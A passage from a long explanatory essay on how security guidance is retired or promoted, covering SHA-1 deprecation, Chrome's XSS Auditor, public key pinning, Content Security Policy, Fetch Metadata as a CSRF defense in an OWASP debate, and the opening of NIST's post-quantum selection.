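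Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ computations. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a method that would take about 2⁶⁹, which was still too many for anyone to carry out publicly. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and, with limited exceptions, disallowed it for digital signatures in 2013, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022).

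Researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017. Finding it took about 2⁶³ computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two files begins. They spent about $75,000 renting 900 graphics cards for two months and used the collision to impersonate someone in PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email. NIST cites their work in its plan to end all protective use of SHA-1 by December 31, 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack.

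The delay did less harm than one might expect from those 25 years. NIST's ban on new signatures took effect about three years before the first public collision, and public certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016. The systems left exposed were mostly those whose owners had not followed the schedule. NIST was still telling federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 in August 2015 (NIST, 2022), and some PGP software still accepted SHA-1 signatures when Leurent and Peyrin published their attack. A government with large computers may have secretly found collisions earlier, so we can't be sure that nobody exploited the delay.

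Many of the remaining uses don't depend on collisions being hard to find. For example, HMAC combines a hash function with a secret key to check that nobody has altered a message, and the known collisions don't let an attacker forge the result.

Moving away from SHA-1 sooner would have locked people out. In December 2015, Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, estimated that 3 to 7 percent of browsers in use could not handle SHA-256, the usual replacement. Many of their users had old phones and no easy way to upgrade. Government equipment poses a similar problem, because vendors have to submit updated products for validation. NIST's Chris Celi said vendors had eight years to do so and warned of a backlog before the deadline, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*.

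NIST could still have moved somewhat faster. The replacement already existed when Wang published. In 2006 NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, but it later gave them three more years.

### Labels for a staged retirement

NIST publishes these schedules in SP 800-131A, which uses a small set of status words. "Acceptable" means an algorithm is approved and has no known security problem when used as directed. "Deprecated" means people may still use it but have to accept some risk. "Legacy use" means people may use it only to handle data that was protected earlier, such as when checking an old signature. "Disallowed" means nobody may use it for the stated purpose.

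NIST assigns a status to each use of an algorithm, so one algorithm can have several. In 2014, SHA-1 was disallowed for creating signatures, allowed as legacy use for checking existing ones, and acceptable in HMAC. A single status for SHA-1 would have either made old signed documents impossible to verify or let people keep signing new ones with it. NIST also attaches dates to these statuses, as it does in its plans for replacing the algorithms that quantum computers threaten.

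The IETF has a simpler system for TLS. Its registry lists every algorithm that TLS software can negotiate, including many that nobody should choose. In 2018 the IETF added a "Recommended" column with the values Y and N. Y means that the IETF has reached consensus that the item is suitable for general use. N is easy to misread because it can mean that an item suits only special cases or that the IETF never evaluated it. The IETF has since added D, for discouraged, which lets developers distinguish an algorithm with a known problem from one that nobody has assessed. However, the column has no dates, so it does not show when a Y might become a D.

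### Giving a workaround an expiry date

Preferring RC4 was an emergency workaround, justified only while browsers lacked a fix for BEAST and nobody had a workable attack on RC4 in TLS. The advice to hash passwords with a dedicated algorithm is lasting, because the reason for it will remain even if the best algorithm changes. Ristic's post contained both kinds of advice. It offered an alternative configuration that put TLS 1.2 ciphers first and RC4 after them for older browsers, which would have moved users off RC4 as they upgraded. But the post included no guidance on when to remove RC4.

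He could have written that sites should prefer RC4 until the major browsers shipped a fix, and that the advice would expire in April 2012 unless he renewed it. He would then have had to decide by that date whether Apple's delay justified keeping everyone else on RC4. He might well have renewed the advice, since nobody had yet published the new attacks. But he would have had to give a reason, and the companies writing compliance tests would have had some warning that the rule was temporary.

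An expiry date also carries a risk, because readers who obey it when no safe replacement exists may reopen the original vulnerability. The date therefore works better as a deadline for reviewing the advice than as an instruction to switch something off. An author who can't commit to the review should probably say so, especially on a volunteer project.

The date also has to reach the people who copied the advice. Ristic put a correction at the top of his 2011 post in March 2013, and Qualys formally deprecated RC4 that September, but a server keeps running its old configuration until someone edits it. Four years later, a reader whose site had received a B and a warning about RC4 was still asking whether turning it off was safe. A comment with a review date next to the setting in the sample configuration might have saved some administrators from asking.

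## Browser defenses that were recommended and then withdrawn or rewritten

Browser makers finally ended the use of RC4 by removing it from their products. They have also removed defenses they had promoted. Between 2010 and 2014, Chrome added three defenses that a website controls through headers, lines of instructions sent with a page. The first, a filter against injected scripts, did not work. Public key pinning worked but could make a site unreachable for months. Content Security Policy, the only one of the three that was repaired, also worked, but nearly every site that used it had settings that gave no protection against injected scripts.

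### Filters for cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script to run in a page that the victim trusts. Suppose a shop's search page repeats whatever the user searched for. The attacker sends the victim a link in which the search term is a script. When the victim opens the link, the page repeats the script and the browser runs it as if the shop had written it. The script can then read the victim's account details or place orders.

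Chrome added its filter, the XSS Auditor, in 2010, according to Bournemouth University's *Google to remove Chrome’s built-in XSS protection (XSS Auditor)*. It looked for scripts in a page that also appeared in the request for that page. When it found one, Chrome either disabled the script or refused to load the page. Chromium's *XSS Auditor* notes that the filter was not meant to stop attacks in which the script was already stored on the site, for instance in a comment.

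Sites controlled the filter with the X-XSS-Protection header. The value "1" made the browser remove suspicious scripts, "1; mode=block" made it block the whole page, and "0" turned the filter off. OWASP used to recommend "1; mode=block". Spring Security, a security framework for Java applications, used that value by default, as the GitHub user candrews noted when asking the project to change it.

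The filter's basic flaw was that it had no way to determine why the same text appeared in both the request and the page, so an attacker could copy a harmless script from the page into a link and make the filter treat the site's own code as an attack. MDN's *X-XSS-Protection header* gives an example in which one script sets a variable to show that the site is in production, and another runs unsafe debugging code if the variable is missing. If the attacker puts the first script in the link, the browser removes it from the page and the debugging code runs, so the filter creates a vulnerability that the page did not otherwise have.

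Blocking the whole page prevents this attack but allows another. The attacker guesses a piece of script on the victim's page, perhaps a line containing a username, and adds the guess to the link. If the browser blocks the page, the guess was right. The attacker can detect the block, for example, by loading the page inside a frame on another site, and so learn things about the page that the browser would never let them read directly.

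In 2019, Chrome changed the default of its XSS Auditor from blocking pages to removing scripts. Braun objected in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* that he and Mario Heiderich had explained the danger in 2013. Within months, Google gave up on the filter. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) cites plentiful bypasses, broken sites and information leaks that had proven difficult to fix. Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019) reports that Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer, said in 2018 that the company had found no evidence of the filter stopping any XSS. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a blocked attack may leave little trace, but there was plenty of evidence that the filter caused problems.

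Google disabled the filter in August 2019. Microsoft had dropped Edge's filter in 2018, according to Really Simple Security's *What is X-XSS-Protection*. In *Intent to Remove*, Apple's Fulgham (2021) announced the filter's removal from WebKit, the engine behind Safari, and described its benefit as "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

OWASP now advises sites to set the X-XSS-Protection header to 0. Mozilla's site-grading service kept deducting points for this setting until a user complained on GitHub and the developers fixed it. A rule in Symbiotic Security's *Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation (‘Cross-site Scripting’)* still treats 0 as a weakness, so a developer who follows OWASP's advice may fail an automated check. About a third of major sites still sent the header in August 2026, according to specification.website's *X-XSS-Protection*, though some were presumably setting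 it to 0, as OWASP recommends.

### Public key pinning

HTTPS relies on hundreds of certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any website. An attacker who tricks or breaks into one can get a certificate for a bank and impersonate it. Google first responded by building a list of the correct keys for its own sites into Chrome. This exposed many fraudulent certificates, according to Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?*, but maintaining the list by hand would not work for the whole web.

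HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let every site publish its own list of accepted public keys. The site sent a header with hashes of the keys and how long the browser should remember them. Until that period ended, the browser refused any connection to the site that did not use one of those keys, even if the certificate was otherwise valid. Chrome supported HPKP from October 2014 and Firefox from January 2015, and the IETF published the standard, RFC 7469, in April 2015.

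A site that lost its pinned keys would therefore lock out its own visitors. The standard required a backup key for this reason, but a site could lose that too. Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* describes how two sites dealt with the risk. Pixabay, an image library, pinned its own keys for a year, so losing them could have kept returning visitors out for that long. GitHub set the period to 300 seconds, which limited any lockout to five minutes but left anyone who had not visited in the past five minutes unprotected.

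Attackers could also use pinning against a site, even one that had never adopted it. Someone who took over a site for a few hours could pin keys that only they held. After the owner regained control, the browsers of people who had visited during the takeover would refuse the real site, and the attacker could demand a ransom for the keys. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Google's Palmer (2017) knew of no confirmed or even rumored case.

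Very few sites took the risk of pinning. In March 2016, fewer than 4,100 certificates, or 0.09 percent of those in Netcraft's survey, came with a pinning header. Palmer cites a scan from August 2016 that found pinning on only 375 of the million most popular sites. About a third of the certificates Netcraft found with the header had mistakes that made browsers ignore it, according to Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning*, and a quarter of the servers using the header listed only one key. These mistakes were mostly harmless, since the site was no worse off than without pinning. A site was in more danger if it configured everything correctly and lost its keys a few months later.

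By then even supporters had doubts. Ristic (2016), in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?*, worried that pinning was "too difficult and too dangerous to use". Mozilla's *Web Security* guidelines rated its benefit as low and its difficulty as maximum, and recommended it only for sites at the highest risk. More guidance should probably rate benefit and difficulty separately, because a single label such as "recommended" would not have shown that pinning offered little benefit and was very difficult to use.

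Palmer proposed removing pinning in October 2017, two and a half years after the standard came out. One respondent thought it deserved at least five years because most sites adopt new cryptography slowly. Another, Phillip Hallam-Baker, was not surprised by the low uptake. He argued that most sites care far more about staying online than about confidentiality, and joked that using pinning took either a world-class cryptography team or world-class overconfidence. I find his explanation more convincing, since more time would not have made a lockout less damaging.

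Chrome removed the feature in January 2019. Firefox disabled it in a test version that November, as Keeler (2019) announced in *intent to unship*. Both browsers kept their built-in lists, and Chrome still pinned a small set of domains three years later (Stark, 2022, *Changes to Chromium’s public key pinning implementation*). Pinning evidently works when browser makers manage the keys together with a few large sites. Other sites go without it, and Keeler gave this unfairness as one of the main reasons Mozilla had hesitated for so long.

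Google recommended another header, Expect-CT, as a replacement. It made browsers reject a site's certificate unless it appeared in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. This is safer because a mistake is easier to undo, but an owner may notice a fraudulent certificate only after someone has used it, and the owner of a small site may never check the logs.

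OWASP now tells developers to avoid pinning and remove it from existing code where possible. It also lists Expect-CT as deprecated, because browsers came to expect certificate logging by default. Veracode's *Enable security headers* still lists pinning among the main types of security header.

### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a site tell the browser which scripts may run. In the original version of CSP, the site lists the hosts it trusts, such as its own server and an analytics company. The browser then refuses scripts from anywhere else, along with any written directly into the page. If an attacker gets past the ordinary precautions against injection, the browser should still refuse to run the injected script.

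In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and their Google colleagues (2016) examined how well this worked in practice. They searched an index of about 106 billion web addresses and found 26,011 distinct policies across nearly 1.7 million hosts. They checked these policies automatically and found that 94.7 percent gave no protection against XSS.

Some of those policies had other purposes or were only in test mode, but the share was almost identical among the 22,425 that were in force and meant to restrict scripts. The most common problem was that 87.6 percent of them used a setting called "unsafe-inline" without the safeguard that would have made it safe. This setting allows scripts written directly into the page, including an attacker's. Sites probably used it because their own pages had many such scripts, and rewriting them would have been a lot of work.

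The researchers could also bypass 51 percent of the 2,437 policies that had no obvious mistake of this kind. Most of these bypasses came from the list of trusted hosts. For example, many servers offer data in a format called JSONP, which wraps the data in a call to a function whose name the requester chooses. An attacker can inject a script tag that points to such a server and put malicious code in place of the function name. The browser runs the code because it comes from a trusted host.

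Of the 15 most common hosts in these lists, 14 allowed some kind of bypass, although two did so only if the policy had another risky setting. Several belonged to Google. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8 percent of policies of that length. Very short lists were much safer. Site owners could hardly have avoided the problem by being careful, because it depended on what other companies kept on their servers.

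An attacker would still need to find a way to inject something into the page, so these figures do not mean that 94.7 percent of the sites were open to attack. But the check covered only a few known types of bypass, so the real share of ineffective policies was probably higher.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the list of hosts with nonces, which the CSP standard already included. A nonce is a random value that the server generates anew for each page. The server puts the nonce in the header and on every script tag it writes, and the browser runs only scripts with the right value. An attacker who injects a script cannot guess the nonce, so the browser does not run the injected script.

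Requiring a nonce causes trouble when a trusted script loads other scripts that don't have one. The researchers proposed a new keyword, "strict-dynamic", that extends trust to scripts loaded by a trusted script. It also makes the browser ignore the list of hosts.

They tested the change on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Its original policy had needed five major revisions in 2015 and had grown to 15 long addresses, at least one of which allowed a JSONP bypass. The application already put nonces on its scripts, so the switch required no rewriting, and nobody had needed to change the policy since.

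The new design has weaknesses too. If a trusted script builds another script's address from text an attacker controls, "strict-dynamic" lets the attacker's script run, whereas a list of hosts might have stopped it. Sites must still rewrite some older kinds of code. The researchers expected nonces to stop a large majority of XSS, based on hundreds of bugs in Google's internal records. But their experience came from Google's own products, and under 1 percent of the policies they surveyed used nonces, so they could not show whether ordinary sites would configure nonces correctly.

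Google's advice to developers now follows the study. *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*, on web.dev, warns that a policy based on a list of hosts is probably not effective against XSS and recommends nonces or hashes instead.

OWASP has updated its advice less thoroughly. As of December 2025, the sample policy from its Secure Headers Project allows scripts only from the site's own host and does not use nonces. Allowing a single host avoids most of the problems described in the study. But a site that needs an analytics script or uses inline scripts cannot adopt the policy unchanged, and the obvious ways to loosen it are the ones that failed. The same page lists "reflected-xss", a CSP setting for controlling the old XSS filters, which was dropped from the standard in 2015, according to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (West, 2016).

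Otherwise, the project handles retired advice better than OWASP's cheat sheets do. It marks each header as a working draft, active, almost deprecated or deprecated, and keeps the entries for deprecated headers, with a warning at the top of each. It also publishes its recommendations in a file that software can read, so a company can update its settings automatically.

### Why browser makers repaired only one of them

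CSP's basic idea, that the browser should run only approved scripts, was sound, but the way sites identified those scripts was flawed. Browser makers could add a better method without breaking existing sites. A site can send one policy that works in both old and new browsers. According to Google's *Strict CSP*, older browsers ignore the parts they don't understand and fall back to a setting that gives no protection but keeps the site working.

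The XSS filter had no comparable fix. It relied on guesses about whether a script was an attack, and attackers could exploit both of its possible responses. A nonce makes guessing unnecessary because the server uses it to mark its own scripts.

Pinning was both effective and dangerous because browsers refused new keys, even ones the site's owner wanted them to accept. A shorter pinning period, such as GitHub's five minutes, reduced both the danger and the protection. A mistake in a CSP header can also break a site, but the owner can correct the header and the next page will load properly, whereas the owner can't remove a mistaken pin already stored in visitors' browsers.

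### What laboratory tests could have caught

A laboratory evaluation could have shown that the XSS filter did not work. Researchers could find the bypasses and leaks with only a browser and a test page, provided they designed attacks for the filter instead of replaying old ones. Braun and Heiderich had described one of the filter's main problems in print six years before Chrome removed the filter.

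Careful analysis of pinning could have shown that lockouts and ransom were possible, since both follow from the design, but laboratory tests could not have measured how often site owners would lose their keys or how few would accept the risk. Early surveys gave some warning. Two months after the standard came out, Kranch and Bonneau reported in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air* (2015) that many developers did not fully understand pinning or a related HTTPS feature, and that a substantial portion used them in invalid or illogical ways.

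CSP would have passed an ordinary laboratory test, because researchers would have written a good policy and watched it block an injected script. They could have found the JSONP bypass, which Weichselbaum and colleagues trace to a 2011 post by Michal Zalewski. But they would not have known that most real policies allowed scripts from a host where the bypass worked. Finding that out required a survey of the web, which became possible only after many sites had adopted CSP.

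Smaller trials can find some of these problems sooner. In 2014, Michael Weissbacher and colleagues tried to write Content Security Policies for three real sites and found it very difficult because secure policies required extensive changes to the sites. A cheat sheet author could ask for a similar trial before recommending any new browser defense, including Fetch Metadata headers, which indicate where a request came from. People who did not design the defense should run the trial on a site with years of old code.

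## Cross-site request forgery: promoting a newer defense

In 2025, OWASP had to decide how strongly to recommend Fetch Metadata headers as a defense against cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Every major browser was already sending them, and they were much simpler to use than the secret tokens OWASP recommended. OWASP first listed the headers as an extra layer of defense. Contributors then argued about whether a defense needs a long history before OWASP can call it sufficient, and in December 2025 OWASP made the headers a full alternative to tokens.

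### A forged bank transfer

Suppose a bank's website has a form for sending money. When a customer logs in, the bank sets a cookie, which the browser attaches to every request it sends to the bank. When the customer submits the form, the browser sends a POST request containing the recipient, the amount and the cookie. The bank checks the cookie and transfers the money.

In an example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, an attacker puts a copy of such a form on another website, with hidden fields that send 1,000 to the attacker. A script submits the form as soon as the page loads. If a customer who is logged in to the bank visits the page, the browser may attach the real cookie, and the bank can't tell the request from one the customer meant to send. The attack works even though the attacker never sees the cookie or the bank's reply.

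Browsers can't stop attaching cookies to requests from other sites without breaking important single sign-on systems, which let people use an account on one site to log in to another (Valsorda, 2025, *Cross-Site Request Forgery*). Filippo Valsorda maintains open-source software for the Go programming language and did this research for the CSRF protection that Go added in August 2025.

### Tokens and why developers forget them

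The classic defense is a token, a large random value that the bank hides in every form it serves. The bank rejects any submission that lacks the right value. An attacker's page can send requests to the bank but can't read the bank's pages, so the attacker can't get the token.

The bank can store a copy of the token with the customer's session, or put a copy in a cookie and check that it matches the one in the form. Using a cookie saves storage, but someone who takes over another part of the bank's domain, such as an old marketing blog, can plant their own cookie and put the matching value in the forged form. Binding each token to one customer's session prevents this.

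An older version of OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* made tokens the primary defense and, in the same edit, moved checking headers to see where a request came from down to defense in depth. Those headers were unreliable at the time. One of them, Referer, gives the address of the page that sent the request. The 2008 paper *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* found, according to Willison's summary of the same name, that Referer had been removed from 3 to 11 percent of requests to a popular advertising network. A bank that required the header would have turned away many real customers.

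The older cheat sheet also said that the major problem with tokens is that developers sometimes forget them. If developers have to protect each of an application's 50 forms separately, and have a 1 percent chance of forgetting each time, the chance that at least one form is unprotected is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Some frameworks avoid this by adding and checking tokens automatically.

Tokens cause problems even when they are automatic. Lock writes in *Automatic CSRF protection based on Fetch Metadata headers* that in ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, opening a second tab invalidates the token in the first. Sites that run on several servers also have to share the keys that protect the tokens. According to a proposal on WordPress's bug tracker, plugins and themes use WordPress's tokens, called nonces, inconsistently, and nonces can complicate caching.

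### Letting the browser report where a request came from

Browsers send Fetch Metadata headers to tell the server how a request arose. The most useful, Sec-Fetch-Site, has four possible values. "Same-origin" means the request came from a page with the same scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), hostname and port. "Same-site" covers other subdomains, so a request from blog.example.com to bank.example.com is same-site but not same-origin. "Cross-site" means the request came from somewhere else, and "none" means the user started it directly, for instance from a bookmark. Scripts can't set the header, so an attacker's page can't misreport where its request came from.

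Valsorda's algorithm combines this header with an older one, Origin, which names the origin that sent the request:

1. Allow all GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, because they are not supposed to change anything.
2. Allow the request if its Origin header is on a list of trusted origins that the developer has set.
3. If Sec-Fetch-Site is present, allow the request when the value is "same-origin" or "none", and otherwise reject it.
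4. If neither header is present, allow the request, because no browser from 2020 or later would have sent it.
5. If only Origin is present, allow the request when its host matches the Host header, which names the site the request is addressed to. Otherwise reject it.

The forged transfer fails at step 3 because the browser labels it "cross-site". The developer doesn't have to change any forms, since a single check can handle every request to the application.

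The algorithm assumes that GET requests are harmless. If a bank transferred money in response to a GET request, an attacker could trigger a transfer with an image tag pointing to the transfer link, and step 1 would allow the request. Browsers send Sec-Fetch-Site only to HTTPS sites and to a developer's own machine. Requests to a plain HTTP site therefore reach step 5, which can wrongly reject real users if a proxy in front of the site has changed the Host header. Valsorda says this is the only case in which the algorithm blocks a legitimate request, but he also wants a narrow bypass for things like single sign-on.

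A browser released between 2020 and 2023 may send Origin but not Sec-Fetch-Site. The Host header doesn't indicate whether the site uses HTTP or HTTPS, so an attacker who controls the victim's network can serve a fake HTTP version of the bank and pass step 5. The bank can mitigate this with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a header that requires browsers to connect only over HTTPS. Browsers released before 2020 may send neither header, in which case step 4 doesn't protect their users.

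Neither tokens nor headers help if the bank's pages are vulnerable to XSS, because an injected script can read the token and the browser will label its requests "same-origin".

### The argument at OWASP

The contributor mkhanas opened issue 1803 because OWASP's cheat sheet did not mention Fetch Metadata. mkhanas proposed a new section under defense in depth, advising developers to start by only logging the requests the check would block, and to fall back on Origin or tokens when a browser did not send the new headers.

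OWASP added the headers as an extra layer, but people commenting on the issue argued that the headers were a complete fix. On November 2, 2025, mkhanas (2025) opened pull request 1875, which moved the section up and presented the headers as an alternative to tokens. A reviewer, nickchomey, thought the new text was still too cautious because it described the headers as "relatively new" and included a caution about old browsers. The reviewer considered old browsers practically irrelevant, since 97.6 percent of users had browsers that supported the headers. The reviewer also objected to calling the headers a "primary" protection because the word still suggested defense in depth. OWASP uses "primary" to mean nearly the opposite, so people who want the same recommendation can evidently disagree about the label.

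Two days later, mkhanas replied that Fetch Metadata had not yet been tested in the real world for as long as tokens, or deployed as widely. When pressed, mkhanas conceded, "I don't have solid evidence that Fetch Metadata isn't as robust" as the reviewer claimed. mkhanas was cautious out of worry that most developers would choose the simpler option and tokens would fall out of use. The reviewer saw nothing wrong with that. On November 7, mkhanas agreed to revise the wording and ask others to review it, especially the people behind Go's version.

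OWASP made the headers a full alternative in December. For at least a month before that, the published cheat sheet contained a weaker recommendation than the one the reviewer thought contributors had agreed on.

The current cheat sheet gives Fetch Metadata its own section alongside the one on tokens. It requires a fallback to Origin or similar headers and tells developers to enforce HTTPS. But OWASP did not update the whole page to match. The introduction still calls tokens "essential" for applications that rely on cookies. The section on SameSite, a cookie setting that limits when browsers send cookies to other sites, recommends combining it with tokens and doesn't mention Fetch Metadata. A developer who reads only these parts could reasonably conclude that the guidance had not changed.

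### Who the headers leave out

All major browsers have supported Sec-Fetch-Site since March 2023, when Safari became the last to add it, but estimates of the share of users with support vary. Edwards, in *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, gives 92 percent, compared with 95 percent for Origin. Willison cited 94.18 percent in October 2025, the reviewer gave 97.6 percent a month later, and the cheat sheet now lists over 98 percent. Support can't have grown that much in a few months, so the differences probably come mostly from how each count treats rare and unidentified browsers.

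These figures matter less than they seem to, because a browser without Sec-Fetch-Site usually still sends Origin. The users at risk are those whose browsers send neither header. Edwards says a site can exclude almost all of them by requiring TLS 1.3, since older browsers will then fail to connect. The only exception he found among major browsers is Firefox 60 to 69, which has a 0 percent share of use according to Can I Use, a site that tracks browser features.

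He still gives only a cautious yes to whether developers can drop tokens. He would also set SameSite on cookies, use HSTS and never change data in response to a GET request. He can't rule out some obscure browser that supports TLS 1.3 but neither header, so he would accept the remaining risk only for a low-value target where a successful attack would do little harm, which excludes the bank. Valsorda is less worried about old browsers because their users have more pressing security problems. He is probably right, but tokens protect those users against CSRF, unlike the headers.

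Implementations differ on what to do when both headers are missing. Go allows the request, and so does the version Microsoft added in preview 6 of .NET 11. In Ruby on Rails (2025), another web framework, new Rails 8.2 applications instead reject any request without a valid Sec-Fetch-Site header by default. A Rails developer who needs to support older browsers can choose a setting that falls back on tokens. The Go approach leaves a few users open to attack, while the Rails default stops them from submitting forms at all. OWASP recommends blocking requests that lack both headers for sensitive operations, which seems right for a bank transfer.

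### How tokens have failed in practice

The contributor's argument from age assumed that tokens were well understood. In *Where We Stand (or Fall)* (2021), Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino examined how well they worked in real frameworks. They reviewed the CSRF defenses of 44 popular web frameworks in five programming languages against 18 kinds of threat, and built a small test application for each framework. They found 157 security risks in 37 frameworks. An attacker could exploit 17 of these risks directly, without any mistake by the developer, and three flaws, in CakePHP, Vert.x-Web and Play, allowed a complete bypass of the defense.

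Many frameworks also left the defense to the developer. Of the 44, 16 had none built in, including Express, Flask and Spring, the most popular for JavaScript, Python and Java. Another 17 had one that was off by default, so only 11 provided protection without any work by the developer.

The other 140 of the 157 risks depended on particular circumstances, such as a developer choosing a weak key, so 157 is not a count of working attacks. Of those 140, 33 were replay risks, in which an attacker can reuse a token they have already obtained. The study covered only default settings, and some frameworks have improved since.

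It didn't test Fetch Metadata either, so it can't show that the headers are safer. But we can count the risks that would disappear without tokens. Of the 157 risks, 10 come from weaknesses in generating tokens, 37 from leaks, 30 from attacks on the cookies involved, and 33 from replay, which makes 110, or 70 percent. Another 25 arise because frameworks don't check GET requests, and these would remain, since Valsorda's algorithm doesn't check them either. The last 22 are other implementation mistakes, and a developer writing a header check could make similar ones.

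Tokens have also had successes. *OWASP Top 10 2007-2017* (Willison, 2018) reports that CSRF was dropped from OWASP's list of the ten most serious web risks in 2017 on the grounds that frameworks protected against it well enough by default. This is hard to reconcile with Likaj and colleagues, who found few defenses on by default and reported a steep rise in known CSRF vulnerabilities. Perhaps a few well-protected frameworks run a large share of sites. An argument for tokens based on their long use should still account for their failures.

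### When time in use counts as evidence

mkhanas was right that the headers had much less history. The specification first appeared in 2019, according to Lock, in *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers*, and Go had included its protection for only three months when the argument took place. The concession about evidence didn't settle the matter either, since Ristic had also seen little evidence against RC4 when he recommended it.

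A defense's long use is good evidence for it when people have been attacking it and someone has recorded what happened. Tokens meet both conditions. Over the years, researchers found that attackers could plant cookies, recover tokens from the size of compressed pages, and guess them from how long a server took to compare two values. Frameworks that fixed these problems have better tokens, but a developer who writes a token system from scratch doesn't benefit from those fixes. For decades nobody kept such a record for scheduled password changes, so their long use showed only that people were accustomed to them.

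We can say fairly precisely what problems with Fetch Metadata might emerge over time. The defense fails if a browser sends the wrong value or if something removes the headers in transit. OWASP's cheat sheet warns that pages loaded in advance and some payment features may produce unexpected values, and says that proxies and other intermediaries commonly remove or change these headers. If an intermediary removes both Sec-Fetch-Site and Origin from a forged request, the Go algorithm will allow the request at step 4.

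The 2008 figures give some idea of how common this might be. Referer was missing from at least 3 percent of requests, but custom headers, which websites define for their own purposes, were removed from only 0.05 to 0.10 percent. Referer can reveal which page someone was reading, which gives privacy software a reason to remove it. Sec-Fetch-Site reveals much less, so its removal rate may be closer to that of custom headers. A large website could measure that rate in a few weeks by logging requests from modern browsers that arrive without Sec-Fetch-Site. Someone could also test every major browser with every known way of sending a cross-site POST request. OWASP's reviewers would have learned more from either test than from waiting another few years.

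The contributor compared Fetch Metadata to SameSite, which people also took years to trust. But the cheat sheet keeps SameSite as an extra layer because it has specific gaps. Under the common "Lax" setting, browsers still send the cookie when the user follows a link, so any GET request that changes data remains open to attack. SameSite also treats requests from every subdomain as same-site, including one an attacker has taken over. OWASP still sets out conditions under which a site may rely on SameSite alone. Nobody in the pull request named a comparable gap in Fetch Metadata.

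The extra-layer label was reasonable at first. Weichselbaum, in *Protect your resources from web attacks with Fetch Metadata*, calls the headers a "strong defense-in-depth mechanism", and the XS-Leaks Wiki's *Fetch Metadata*, a guide to attacks that leak information between sites, also recommends them for defense in depth. Before 2023, a site that relied on Sec-Fetch-Site alone would have left Safari users without its protection, but this reason for the label no longer applied once Safari added support. If guidance had said "extra layer until Safari supports it", OWASP could have reconsidered the label two years earlier.

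MDN already lists Fetch Metadata as a primary defense, but its sample code accepts same-site requests, which Valsorda's algorithm rejects. A developer who copies that code trusts every subdomain, much as they would by relying on SameSite. Recommending Fetch Metadata as a primary defense is not enough, because the protection depends on which header values the server accepts.

Adoption has grown since OWASP's decision. Willison (2026), in *datasette PR #2689*, describes replacing tokens with a header check in Datasette, his tool for publishing data. He based it on Go's version and Valsorda's research, and Microsoft's algorithm for .NET 11 is nearly identical to Go's. All three projects rely largely on the same analysis, so their adoption of the design isn't independent confirmation that it is sound. The WordPress proposal cites OWASP's recommendation and adoption by other frameworks, so a mistake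 in the original analysis could spread to many projects. But each new deployment tests whether the check breaks legitimate requests on a different kind of site.

Microsoft has not settled on a label either. In .NET 11, some kinds of application use only the header check, while those built with MVC or Razor Pages, two older parts of the framework, still require tokens as well. Microsoft's documentation calls the combination defense in depth. Lock finds this "a bit disingenuous" and asks why, if both are better, Microsoft turned tokens off for Blazor, a newer part of the framework.

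## Post-quantum cryptography: public attack as the entry test

OWASP's contributors argued about the age of Fetch Metadata partly because they had no agreed way to test the technique. Cryptographers have an agreed test, which is to publish a design in full, invite everyone to break it, and wait several years before relying on it. Starting in 2016, NIST used this method to choose replacements for most of the internet's public-key cryptography. In 2022, two candidates that had survived almost the whole process were broken within six months of each other, one 17 years after its invention and the other after 11.

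### Why replace cryptography that still works

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that share no secret agree on one over an open network, and it makes digital signatures possible. Most of the internet uses either RSA, which an attacker could break by factoring very large numbers, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody is known to have built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that researchers believe are hard even for a quantum computer.

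The replacements have to be in place well before such a machine exists, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Data that must stay secret for *x* years is at risk if a quantum computer arrives in fewer than *x* + *y* years, where *y* is the years needed to switch to new cryptography. A hospital that must keep records private for 25 years and needs 10 years to upgrade should start 35 years before a quantum computer arrives. The upgrade may take longer than 10 years, given how long SHA-1 stayed in use.

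Signatures are less urgent, since a forger needs the quantum computer while people still accept the old signature. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that this is why key exchange has moved to post-quantum algorithms first.

### From 69 candidates to three standards

NIST issued its call in December 2016 and received 82 submissions by the following November. Each team had to supply a full specification, working code, specific key sizes and an estimate of how hard each size was to break. Breaking the lowest security level had to be about as hard as finding a 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher, by brute force. These estimates gave attackers a definite target, because an attack that needed fewer computing resources than estimated would show that the design was weaker than claimed.

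| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round begins | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 (7 finalists, 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | Selection | 4 chosen, 4 kept for a fourth round |
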